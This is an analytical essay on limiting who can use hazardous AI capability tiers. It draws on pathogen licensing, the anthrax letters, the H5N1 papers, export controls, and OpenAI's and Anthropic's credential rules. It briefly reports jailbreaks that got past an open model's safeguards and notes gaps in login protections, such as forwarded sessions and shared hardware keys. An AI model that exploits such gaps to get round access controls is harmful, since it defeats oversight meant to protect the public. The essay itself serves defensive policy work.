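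A short lag greatly increases the number of people who can hold a key. At p = 0.0001, a 5% risk allows about 513 person-years, or about 1,000 people if the key matters for six months and about 2,000 if it matters for three. These figures are for a single release. If the same 1,000 people get a new key to a more capable model every six months, the chance that at least one key leaks while it still matters is about 40% over five years.

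### Whether a leak matters if the ability will soon be free

The calculation assumes that a leak is harmful only to the extent that it adds to what people can already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed this argument for openly released models and calls the additional danger the marginal risk. It says that anyone who wants to show that this risk is large should describe the threat, the existing risk, the existing defences, the evidence that an open model adds to the risk, how easily defenders could adapt, and the remaining uncertainties. It examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had not covered all of these points.

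What a criminal could do with a leaked key to a cybersecurity tier would be compared with what they can do using the best open-weight model and ordinary hacking tools. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cybersecurity skills of any open-weight model when it was released in June 2026, but that it was still significantly less capable than the best closed American models. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) was therefore premature in arguing that month that open models had already made the restrictions on Mythos pointless.

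Uren's argument became much stronger when GLM-5.3 came out in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, write that the model can build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview could in April. In their tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. These findings mean that a leak of Mythos Preview today would add much less than in April. The researchers work for Anthropic, however, which has an interest in showing that a rival's open model is dangerous.

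Kapoor and colleagues judged in 2024 that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. GLM-5.3 has made that judgement out of date, and they had expected the risks to change as models improved. Their method still works if the comparison is up to date. They warn that it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers, so it is not enough on its own to decide whether to issue a key.

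A more serious objection is that a few weeks can be enough for lasting harm. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studied the time between when a fix for the Firefox browser is published and when it reaches users' computers. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes into working attacks on six recent releases before users received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker can steal passwords or files in that time, and the victims cannot undo the theft once the fix arrives or everyone has the same model.

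Harm therefore does not grow steadily with the number of days. If a criminal can do most of the damage in the first week, cutting off access after 14 days reduces exposure 13-fold but reduces harm by much less. A hosted provider has to find a leak quickly to get the full benefit of revocation. For an irrevocable key, the most important factor is whether defenders have had time to repair their systems before the leak. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and a leak on the first day would leave them none.

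A leak can also shorten the lag, because other developers could train an open model on the leaked tier's answers, as some have already done with Claude's. If someone leaks a key and then points out that the ability became freely available three months later, the leak may be part of the reason.

The lag may be quite different in biology, and AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity results to other fields. Some evidence suggests the lag there is short. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model when OpenAI tested it in August 2025 on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. A year later, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety organisation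 SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading closed models on biology tasks.

But such tests only cover abilities that developers have already allowed into open models. If they all filtered the most dangerous biology out of their training data, a restricted tier could stay ahead of open models for years. Defenders would also gain less from the delay, because they can fix a browser within weeks but cannot immunize people against a virus that nobody has made yet. If a biology key stayed dangerous for ten years, keeping the risk to 5% would mean that only about 50 people could hold it at p = 0.0001, and only five at p = 0.001.

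## Vetting and licensing the holders

An issuer that chooses its holders well can admit more of them at the same risk, because each is less likely to leak. AI developers have little experience of this, but governments have decided for decades who may keep anthrax, read sensitive research or learn how to make parts for weapons. Pathogens are an especially useful comparison because, like keys, they are easy to copy. A thief who takes a few cells can grow more.

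### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program decides who may hold select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten people, animals or plants. They include the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and the poison ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the programme together. It controls access in several steps:

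1. The laboratory registers and names the agents it wants to hold, the rooms where it will keep them and the people who will work with them. It also appoints an official who is responsible for following the rules.
2. The FBI carries out a security risk assessment of each person. This is an electronic search of records for facts that bar someone by law, such as a serious criminal conviction, unlawful presence in the country or commitment to a mental institution. An approval lasts for up to three years.
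3. The laboratory keeps an inventory of its stored agents and a record of who has had access to them.
4. Inspectors visit the laboratory. The programme aims to issue its final report on each inspection within 30 business days.
5. The laboratory asks for permission before each transfer, and it may send agents only to another registered laboratory.
6. The laboratory immediately reports any theft, loss or release. A loss means that it cannot account for some material, and a release includes an accident that exposes a worker.

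The programme's latest annual report, published in September 2025, gives these figures for 2024:

| | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered institutions | 230 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| Approvals during the year, including renewals | 4,210 |
| People refused | 18 |
| Inspections | 196 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |
| Matters passed to the FBI for possible investigation | 14 |
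| Reports of theft | 0 |
| Reports of loss | 9 |
| Reports of release | 273 |

The FBI's check turned away 18 people, about 0.4% of those it assessed, seven of them because they were in the country unlawfully. The check may still be useful despite the low figure, because employers screen their staff before putting them forward and people who know they would fail have little reason to apply. But it searches records, so it cannot detect a grudge, debt or plan that nobody has recorded.

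The absence of thefts is encouraging, and it gives designers of key schemes a rough upper limit on the leak rate, which they otherwise lack. Suppose each approved person has a yearly probability p of committing a theft that somebody notices. The chance of a year with no such theft is (1 − p)^8902, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.00034, so a much higher p would be hard to reconcile with the record. But if 1,000 people held an unlock key and each had a 0.00034 probability of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would still be about 29%. The estimate also leaves out thefts that nobody noticed.

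Such thefts are possible because an inventory of living material counts containers, so a scientist can take a drop from a flask without changing the count. The Federal Select Agent Program found that eight of the nine losses in 2024 were record-keeping mistakes, and in the other case the laboratory recovered the missing material. Inventories are therefore good at finding clerical errors and misplaced vials, but they would probably miss a careful insider.

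The reports of release are a better sign that the system works. None of the 273 incidents led to illness, death, or transmission among workers or outside a laboratory, so laboratories evidently report minor accidents too. They may be willing to because they seldom lose their registration over a report. Since the programme began in 2003, it has recorded no deaths among laboratory workers and no illnesses among the public from regulated work.

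This vetting takes time. In 2024 the programme received three new applications and had 12 earlier ones pending, but it approved only seven institutions. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access in two days. The programme has more to check, since a laboratory must show that it can contain a disease as well as prevent its theft. But its regulators still need longer even though they have far fewer applicants than a company selling software.

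### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Announce Formal Conclusion of Investigation*, the attacks killed five people and sickened 17. The department closed the case in February 2010 and concluded that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. Ivins had studied anthrax for many years at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases in Maryland. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

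Part of that evidence was genetic. Investigators found unusual variants of the bacterium in the letters and looked for the same variants in laboratory samples. The Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation, Harvard Poll Questions Public's Preparedness for Anthrax Attack* (2010) quotes the *Amerithrax Investigative Summary*, which states that investigators traced the spores to a single flask and by 2007 had conclusively identified a batch that Ivins had created and maintained.

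The National Academy of Sciences reviewed this work at the FBI's request. Its committee found in February 2011 that the genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The same variants might have arisen independently in another culture, and investigators had not fully explored this possibility. The committee concluded that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, and it did not judge whether Ivins was guilty.

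Even a certain match would have identified only the flask, not the person who used it, because other people also had access to it. Prosecutors therefore also relied on other evidence. The exhibits listed in the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Documents* include a laboratory notebook and a chart of the hours Ivins spent in the laboratory at night. Traitor tracing has the same weakness when several colleagues share one marked copy.

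If the FBI was right, the attacker was someone the government had trusted with anthrax for two decades. A panel of behavioural experts led by the psychiatrist Gregory Saathoff later studied Ivins's medical records. It concluded in a report released in 2011 that his history of mental illness would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the army had known about it. Other people knew about this history, but they did not decide who had access.

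#### The rules that followed

Before the attacks, a laboratory that kept select agents had to register only if it sent or received them. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred several groups of people from possessing the agents, and a law of June 2002 required every holder to register and the FBI to check everyone with access.

These rules would probably not have stopped Ivins, who kept his access for years after the checks began. Congress passed them before investigators suspected him, when many people still thought the letters might have come from foreign terrorists. Registration let the government know where anthrax was, and the FBI's check excluded people who were clearly disqualified. Neither was designed to detect a respected scientist whose mental state was getting worse.

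The government dealt with that problem more directly after it identified Ivins. Executive Order 13546 of July 2010 required agencies to secure select agents according to the risk of misuse, theft, loss and accidental release. In 2012 regulators placed the most dangerous agents, including anthrax, in a new category called Tier 1. Laboratories must now assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, keep watching for problems afterward, and have staff report concerns about themselves and their colleagues. By the end of 2024, 52% of registered institutions held at least one Tier 1 agent.

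This brings in people who see the holder every day and can notice changes that never reach an FBI database. But colleagues may not want to report a friend, and a scientist who expects to lose access may hide an illness instead of getting treatment. It is also hard to measure how well the assessments work, because when a laboratory turns someone away, nobody learns what that person would have done with the anthrax.

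### The bird flu papers

The select agent rules apply to physical material. In 2011 the US government tried to decide who should receive information, which is a much harder problem.

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people. The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* reports 615 confirmed human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013. Almost everyone had caught it from poultry, because the virus does not pass easily between people. Two research groups with US government funding wanted to know whether that could change. Ron Fouchier's group at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin both made altered viruses that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as a model for human flu. Fouchier sent a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent one to *Nature*.

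The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee of experts, whether the journals should publish. The board unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The health department agreed and passed this advice to the journals, which did not have to follow it.

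Laboratories that monitor bird flu could use the details to look for dangerous mutations in nature, so on 20 December 2011 the government promised to set up secure access for people with a legitimate need. The journals were willing to leave out the details only if such a system existed. The government's announcement appears in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013).

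On 20 January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days. The World Health Organization (WHO) then brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February to find a practical solution. They read the full and shortened papers under strict security and reached a consensus that leaving out the details was not workable for these two papers.

The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised versions. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. The majority now thought the papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm. An author had explained that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe, not when the animals caught it through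 the air. The majority also saw clearer benefits for monitoring the disease and worried that withholding the data would damage cooperation with other countries. The six dissenters considered Fouchier's paper immediately useful for misuse and expected little near-term benefit from it.

The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) accepted the board's advice on 20 April, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported. Fouchier still needed permission from the Dutch government, which treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export. The government eventually granted it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's study in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

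### Why selective distribution failed

The need-to-know system never leaked, because nobody managed to build it. The documents give several reasons, and most of them concern preparation and law.

Nobody had prepared a system in advance, although John Steinbruner and colleagues at the University of Maryland had studied a similar case about five years earlier. They concluded that the government would need a way to give such information to a limited group of vetted users. According to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*, they told the NSABB, to no effect. Paul Keim, the board's chair, said that working out the distribution was "not our job" and might fall to the government. The government then tried to design an international system in about three months while two journals waited.

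Nobody had agreed on rules for sharing the details either. The participants in Geneva asked who would qualify to receive them, which organisation would decide, how it could send them securely and whether recipients would keep them confidential, but found no workable answers in two days. The people who most needed the information worked in laboratories in many countries, including poor countries where the virus was circulating in poultry, so a small, easily supervised group would have left many of them out.

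Export control law made it harder to share the bird flu papers with a few people than with everyone. Alice Gast, who had recently co-chaired an expert panel on how export controls affect science, explained in GBH's *Bird Flu Studies Mired in Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) that basic research is exempt from the controls only while scientists share the results openly. Fouchier and Kawaoka lost the exemption once they agreed to restrict their papers. Officials then had to obtain American and Dutch export licences so that foreign experts at the March meeting could read the new versions. The experts received only paper copies, which they had to hand back.

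US policy on basic research also had no suitable middle category. Under presidential directive NSDD-189, the government leaves fundamental research unrestricted unless it is dangerous enough to classify. Classification would have kept the details from most of the foreign public health laboratories that needed them. Michael Imperiale, a member of the NSABB, told NPR (in a report republished by GBH) that officials had described legal and security obstacles that made it impossible to share the details with only some people. The board then had to choose between full publication and none.

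The official record is more cautious. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) states that officials had not found a suitable system by March but were still exploring options. The board's published reasons for changing its mind were mainly scientific. Both accounts may be true, since the details seemed less dangerous and were also harder to withhold without a system for sharing them.

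A working system might not have kept the details secret for long. The participants in Geneva noted that the experiments used familiar techniques, so knowledgeable scientists could have worked out what the journals had removed. The biodefence expert Richard Ebright told Butler in *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* that many flu researchers had already seen the papers. The restriction in December therefore came too late to control who had the details.

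The Geneva group was not neutral, however. Its members were mainly flu researchers, and Fouchier and Kawaoka took part. Keim also attended and was reportedly disappointed with the result. Both sides in the NSABB's 12-to-6 vote still agreed that there was a critical need for a way to share sensitive research with selected people. The case is good evidence that an issuer cannot improvise such a system during a dispute, but weak evidence about how well one built in advance would work.

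Wrongly withholding the details would also have been easier to correct than wrongly publishing them, because the journals could have published them a year later but could not have withdrawn them from readers. In its draft report of November 2012, the NSABB suggested delaying publication of some findings until vaccines or treatments were widely available. It proposed restricting research mainly when the potential harm was large and imminent, countermeasures were lacking, and a malicious reader would need little further knowledge or equipment.

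### American rules for dual-use research since 2012

On the day the NSABB began its second meeting, the government published a policy for identifying dangerous research before researchers wrote it up. It required agencies to review the projects they funded on certain pathogens and toxins. A 2014 policy covered research institutions, and a 2017 policy covered work that might create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

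The May 2024 policy combined and extended these rules. Scientists had to identify two categories of research: work with listed agents that could yield directly dangerous results, and work that could create or enhance a pathogen with pandemic potential. Their institution reviewed the project and wrote a risk-reduction plan, which the funding agency had to approve. Institutions had a year to prepare.

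The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) describes gain of function as a genetic change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. The NIH withdrew its instructions for following the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025), no other agency had told institutions by 9 May how it would apply the order, although the institutions had already set up procedures for the old rules. The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they took more than 14 months.

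#### The policy of July 2026

The current rules are in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* of 20 July 2026, which bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This means work with a biological agent that is likely enough to produce one of seven outcomes, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, and could seriously harm society. It also bans funding for life sciences research in countries of concern, or with institutions or individuals of concern elsewhere abroad.

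Projects that might turn out to be dangerous have to pass several reviews:

- The lead scientist attests in writing whether the project meets the definition, and the institution certifies that the application is truthful.
- If the project might meet it, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts weigh the risks and benefits. They then write a plan for keeping the work from becoming dangerous.
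- A single national review body examines the plan and advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. In an emergency, or for research critical to national security, it can take 30 days.
- The institutional committee checks at least once a year that the scientist is following the plan.

A scientist whose work may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. The review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' attestations that their work is not dangerous. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant agreements must also make compliance material to payment, which would help the government sue an institution for false claims.

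Under the older rules, scientists started from a list of pathogens. They now have to start from the possible consequences, as Cobb (2026) points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. This could catch a dangerous experiment with a microbe that nobody had thought to list, but it is harder to apply. ASPR, the health department's preparedness agency, calls the policy a single, clear standard in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, but scientists still have to decide what counts as a "substantial risk" and as "significant negative societal consequences". The NSABB's 18 voting members disagreed about one paper after reading it and questioning its author, so thousands of scientists judging their own proposals will disagree too.

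The policy also has large gaps. It mainly controls federal money, so institutions that receive none are only encouraged to follow it. Officials acknowledge that they would need new legislation to stop all such research. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person of concern. The rules apply once a federally funded scientist proposes to make a designed agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology.

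It is too early to judge how well the policy works. Research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their committees, and the suspension of funding continues until agencies have issued guidance and the new reviews are in place. The policy asks journals to consider reviewing risky papers more strictly and lets reviewers make restrictions on sharing information part of a project's plan, but it does not create the need-to-know channel that the NSABB called essential in 2012. A journal editor who received another paper like Fouchier's would still have no official system for sending the methods to selected laboratories.

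Congress could go further and license individual scientists, an option the Congressional Research Service listed after the H5N1 dispute. Only licensed researchers could carry out such experiments or read the full results. The Service warned that tighter controls of this kind might reduce the number and quality of studies. Licensing would create a known group of readers, but the government would then need to vet people in every country where the results were useful.

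### Export licences for knowledge

Export controls already require licences for sharing some kinds of knowledge. The US Commerce Department regulates exports of goods, software and technology, and it defines technology as the information needed to develop, produce or use a product. A company that emails a controlled design abroad is exporting technology.

A company can also export technology without sending anything abroad. If it reveals a design to a foreign national in Texas, US regulations treat this as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. Explaining the design in a meeting can be enough, as can showing the person equipment that reveals how it works. US permanent residents are exempt. The June 2026 directive against Anthropic applied the same idea to the company's foreign employees.

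This rule reflects the fact that a person who understands a design can take it home without carrying a file, which is also why inspectors cannot enforce it at a border. The government instead relies on companies to work out which employees are foreign, which technology is controlled and which combinations need a licence. A company that makes a mistake may export controlled technology without ever finding out.

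Published information is outside the regulations if anyone can get it and is free to pass it on. A licence requirement could not keep a foreign engineer from reading a journal on sale everywhere, so it would burden American readers without protecting the secret. The constitutional protection of free speech also makes it hard for the US government to stop a publisher. The Dutch government was aware of this in 2012. Fouchier told NPR, in a report that GBH republished, that *Science* would have a right to publish as soon as he formally submitted the paper, and that the Dutch government wanted to prevent this through export control.

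The exemption can make it harder to share research carefully than to publish it. A scientist can post a fundamental research result publicly without a licence, but if they send it only to 50 vetted laboratories, export controls may apply to each foreign recipient. Governments could solve this with a general licence for an approved group, but they would have to write it before a dispute starts.

### Export controls on model weights

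In January 2025 the Biden administration's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion applied export licensing to AI model weights for the first time. It required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, those whose developers had not published the weights. It applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a threshold no openly released model was known to have exceeded. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could export to many destinations without a licence if they met security conditions.

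Published weights were exempt, like other published technology. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with less computation than the most powerful open model, so the control would have narrowed each time somebody published a larger one. This makes sense if the aim is to protect only what foreign users cannot already download, but training computation is a poor measure of danger. A small model trained for biology might be more hazardous than a much larger general one, and the rule would have let its developer export the weights freely.

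Nobody found out how well the control worked, because the Commerce Department, now under President Trump, dropped the framework two days before companies had to comply with most of it. On 13 May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the framework and told its officials not to enforce it. It argued that the rules would stifle American innovation and harm relations with the many countries that the framework had placed in a lower tier.

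China proposed its own controls on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described a draft list of 23 AI technologies, some of which concern models and agents. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use one in China through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public would be exempt, and developers who release models openly would have a simpler licensing procedure. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

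The Chinese draft and the abandoned American rule both focus on copies that leave the developer's control. That is sensible, because a government can order a company to stop serving foreign customers but can't make those customers delete copies they already have. The American directive of June 2026 instead restricted the use of hosted models, which Anthropic could have cut off later if a danger had appeared. Both governments also place few restrictions on published weights, so a developer can avoid most of the controls by publishing a model's weights.

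### What a licence can and cannot do

Licensing selects holders partly by making them apply. Applicants have to give a name, an address and a reason, and accept inspections or audits, which discourages people who want to stay anonymous from applying at all. The select agent programme's 18 refusals therefore understate its effect, although nobody can tell by how much. Selection is weakest against someone like Ivins, who had a real job, a good reason for access and no disqualifying record that the authorities had found.

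A licence also gives the holder something to lose. A university that depends on federal grants has reason to fear a five-year ban. A company that deliberately violates US export rules can be fined, and its managers can go to prison for up to 20 years. These penalties work best on institutions that expect to exist in ten years and on people who expect to be caught. They have much less effect on someone who plans to sell one copy anonymously or does not expect to survive an attack.

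Tracing makes the threat more credible, but it can be slow. Even with the spores to examine, investigators needed about six years to settle on the flask they believed was the source of the anthrax. A leaked unlock key that is the same for every holder would give them no comparable evidence.

The duty to report is probably the most useful part of a licence after a leak, because an issuer cannot respond to something it does not know about. A named official at each institution has to receive reports of leaks and pass them on. At xAI, GitGuardian's first warning had reached only the employee who published the key. The licensing authority has to set penalties carefully, because if a laboratory loses its licence whenever it reports a missing vial, other laboratories will delay reporting while they search for theirs. The duty also works only if someone other than the thief notices the loss.

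None of these powers can retrieve a copy. When the government revokes a select agent registration, the laboratory has to stop work immediately, secure its agents and follow instructions for disposing of them. Inspectors can watch staff destroy every vial on the inventory, but they can't destroy one that a scientist took home before they arrived, or find it if nobody else knows it exists. The foreign experts who read the bird flu papers in March 2012 returned every sheet but still knew what they had read.

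## Issuing credentials that are hard to share or steal

An issuer vets people to decide who should have access, but a server receives only the credential that comes with a request. If a vetted tester gives a password to a friend or types it into a fake login page, the server can't identify the user. So after vetting, the issuer of a hosted tier still has to decide whom to verify, what to bind the credential to, how long it lasts, what it gives access to and what to record. OpenAI and Anthropic have both made these decisions for their cybersecurity models, and both changed some of them within months.

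### Verifying a person or an organisation

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, launched as Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers. With Daybreak Blue, OpenAI's general models refuse fewer defensive tasks, such as analysing malicious software. Daybreak Red adds models trained for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6-Cyber, and covers authorised attacks and writing exploits. Individuals can apply only for Blue.

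Individual applicants verify their identity with a government ID through Persona, an identity verification company, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Persona also verifies businesses that apply, and OpenAI then decides whether they are suitable (OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*).

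Anthropic uses Persona too. Its Cyber Verification Program allows one application per organisation. An owner or administrator must submit it with the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, which makes one official responsible for the grant. At the two higher levels, the organisation also attests that it has run background checks on its staff.

AI companies have moved more slowly in biology. Anthropic announced its Life Sciences Verification Program together with Mythos 5.1 (Liu, *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*). In September scientists could join only by invitation (IntuitionLabs, *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, 2026). Anthropic developed the programme with the US government and mentions the first participants in *Expanding support for scientists*. OpenAI's equivalent is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement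 with the company (OpenAI, *Life Science Research Special Access Program*). Starting with a few known institutions is sensible when an answer given to the wrong person could help them grow a virus, but it leaves out smaller laboratories.

### Binding the credential to a device

An API key is a bearer credential: a program proves its access by sending the key with every request, so anyone who has a copy can use it. A passkey lets a user prove that they have a secret without sending it. The strongest kind is stored on a hardware security key, a small device that the user plugs into a computer or taps on a phone. When the user registers the device with a website, it creates two linked numbers, a private key that never leaves the device and a public key that it sends to the server. The server can use the public key to check signatures made with the private key, but not to make them.

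Each login then works as follows:

1. The server generates a long random number, called a challenge, and sends it to the user's browser.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the website that is actually open.
3. The device looks for a private key that it created for that website. If it finds one, it waits for the user to touch it and may also ask for a PIN.
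4. The device signs a record of the login: signature = Sign(private key, challenge + website address + other login data)
5. The server checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own. If everything matches, the user is logged in.

Suppose a tester follows a link in an email to a perfect copy of OpenAI's login page at a slightly different address. A password typed there would go to the attacker. With a passkey, the browser gives the device the false address, and the device signs nothing because it has no private key for that address. Forwarding a real challenge from OpenAI wouldn't help the attacker, because the address would still be wrong.

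An attacker who records a genuine signature cannot reuse it to log in, because each login has a new challenge. A password stolen from another website is useless if the account has no password.

Many people keep their passkeys in a password manager or cloud account that copies them to all their devices. A thief who breaks into that account may get the passkeys, and some password managers let users share them deliberately. A credential bound to one device prevents both, because nobody can copy the secret off the device in normal use.

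OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to have at least one passkey of this kind. During registration, the device sends a signed statement about its model, which OpenAI checks, accepting only certified models that cannot export their private keys. A passkey saved on a phone or laptop does not meet the requirement, though the user may keep it for ordinary logins.

#### What a passkey does not stop

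The exchange proves that someone has the device and knows its PIN, if it has one. It does not prove that the person is loyal, so a holder who secretly works for a criminal group can log in normally and ask the group's questions. A holder could also lend out the device, but only to one person at a time.

A passkey also does not protect the session after login, and the thieves copied sessions from Claude users. A passkey holder can exploit the same gap by logging in once and running a program that forwards requests from strangers. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview reportedly had a contractor's credentials. A hardware key would have stopped them if they had only a copied password, but not if the contractor was willing to log in for them.

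Shared company accounts are another gap. If six colleagues use one account and keep its security key in a drawer, every login is valid and the provider cannot tell who made it.

A government could also order a company to use its legitimate access on the government's behalf. No login system can prevent that, so the provider has to consider it before approving the company. Anthropic considers whether somebody might compel an organisation to provide access and whether the organisation might pass the capability on. It is more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

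### OpenAI's rules for login and recovery

OpenAI tightened its rules for individual members in two steps. *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) made new account protections compulsory from 1 June for individuals who use its most capable and permissive cybersecurity models. At first, a passkey stored in software was enough. On 10 August, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced that all individual members would need hardware keys from 1 September. The current help pages give existing members until 1 October. Anyone who missed the deadline could still use ChatGPT, but only with ordinary access.

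Advanced Account Security turns off passwords and the login codes that OpenAI sends by email or text message. Users must register at least two secure login methods, one of which works across devices. Sessions are shorter, so users have to log in more often, and they receive an email about logins to their account.

The protections also cover account recovery, since an attacker who can't get past a hardware key may try to persuade support staff to reset the account. OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security* explains that email and text-message recovery no longer work, and that support staff cannot reset the password or add a new login method. Users instead save recovery keys. Each key works once, and the account opens only 48 hours after someone enters it.

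A recovery key is itself a bearer credential, so a thief could use a stolen one. The waiting period gives the account owner a chance to notice and respond. But an owner who loses every login method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

OpenAI can also withdraw Daybreak access if a member turns off Advanced Account Security or no longer has a qualifying hardware key. The member must then fix the problem, verify their identity again and reapply. A thief who got into an account and switched it back to a password could therefore lose access to the hazardous tier.

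Organisations follow different rules. Companies often use single sign-on, in which employees log in to their employer's system and that system confirms their identity to OpenAI. In April, OpenAI let organisations keep using single sign-on if they attested that it included a phishing-resistant login method. An organisation with Daybreak Red must now enforce single sign-on wherever it uses the tier. Single sign-on lets an employer end a departing employee's access everywhere by closing one account.

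The drawback is that OpenAI relies on the employer's system. An attacker who takes over that system, or a dishonest administrator, could create a valid login for an outsider. Under the published rules, OpenAI itself checks the hardware keys of individuals, who can apply only for the less dangerous tier, but organisations with access to the more dangerous tier manage their own logins. OpenAI could close this gap by asking Red users for a signature from a hardware key that OpenAI itself has registered.

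### Limiting how long a credential lasts

A program that runs overnight has nobody to touch a security key, so programs usually use API keys. When customers create an ordinary API key, Anthropic lets them choose a lifetime, such as three hours or 30 days, or no expiry.

The Cyber Verification Program is stricter. Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access allows only API keys that expire within seven days, and after that date it allows none. Workspaces with Red Team or Specialized Access must already have API keys turned off.

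Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement. The customer's identity system gives the program a signed statement identifying it. Anthropic checks the signature and compares the statement with rules the customer set. If the statement satisfies the rules, Anthropic returns an access token, a temporary credential for one account in the customer's organisation. By default, the token lasts ten minutes.

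The token is still a bearer credential, so anyone who copies it can use it, but the copy stops working within ten minutes. A stolen seven-day key can work for up to 1,008 times as long. Even a seven-day limit would have helped xAI, whose leaked key worked for about two months.

Short credential lifetimes work best when a credential has ended up in published code or an old backup. They do much less against an attacker who controls the customer's computer, because the attacker can keep requesting new credentials.

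OpenAI still uses API keys for Daybreak. By default, GPT-6 Cyber, a newer model that requires separate approval, also requires a list of permitted network addresses. A thief who copies a key from a company's code can then use it only by sending requests through the company's network. OpenAI's onboarding guide does not mention this requirement for GPT-5.6-Cyber, so a stolen key for that model may work from anywhere.

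| Credential | Can a thief copy it? | How long a copy works |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Yes, for example through a fake login page | Until somebody changes it |
| API key with no expiry | Yes | Until somebody disables it |
| Seven-day API key | Yes | Up to seven days |
| Access token | Yes | Ten minutes by default at Anthropic |
| Passkey in a cloud account | Yes, by breaking into the cloud account | Until the user removes the passkey |
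| Passkey on a hardware key | Not in normal use; the thief has to take the device | No copy exists |
| Login session | Yes | Until it expires or the provider ends it |

### Limiting what a credential opens

If approving an organisation gave every employee access to the hazardous tier, a thief could target the most careless employee. Both companies therefore require most organisations to turn the tier on for particular groups of users or programs.

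At OpenAI, approval takes effect only after an administrator enables Daybreak for chosen roles or a specific API project. In the coding tool Codex, users also have to switch it on before making a request, so they do ordinary work with the standard safeguards. Administrators should know before a leak happens that turning access on or off for an API project can take about 15 minutes to work.

Anthropic's business customers divide their programs and staff into workspaces. An administrator assigns the grant to particular workspaces, as Anthropic's *Assign a program to workspaces in Claude Console* explains. For the Cyber Verification Program, the administrator cannot choose the default workspace. Every administrator in the organisation counts towards the limit of 75 or 25 users, which gives companies a reason to have fewer of them. Administrators are attractive targets because they can admit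 other people.

The separation is weaker on Anthropic's Team plan for smaller organisations. Defense Access on that plan applies to everyone in the organisation, including people who never do security work, and the company cannot restrict it. A small company that wants tighter control needs a different plan or a separate organisation for its security staff.

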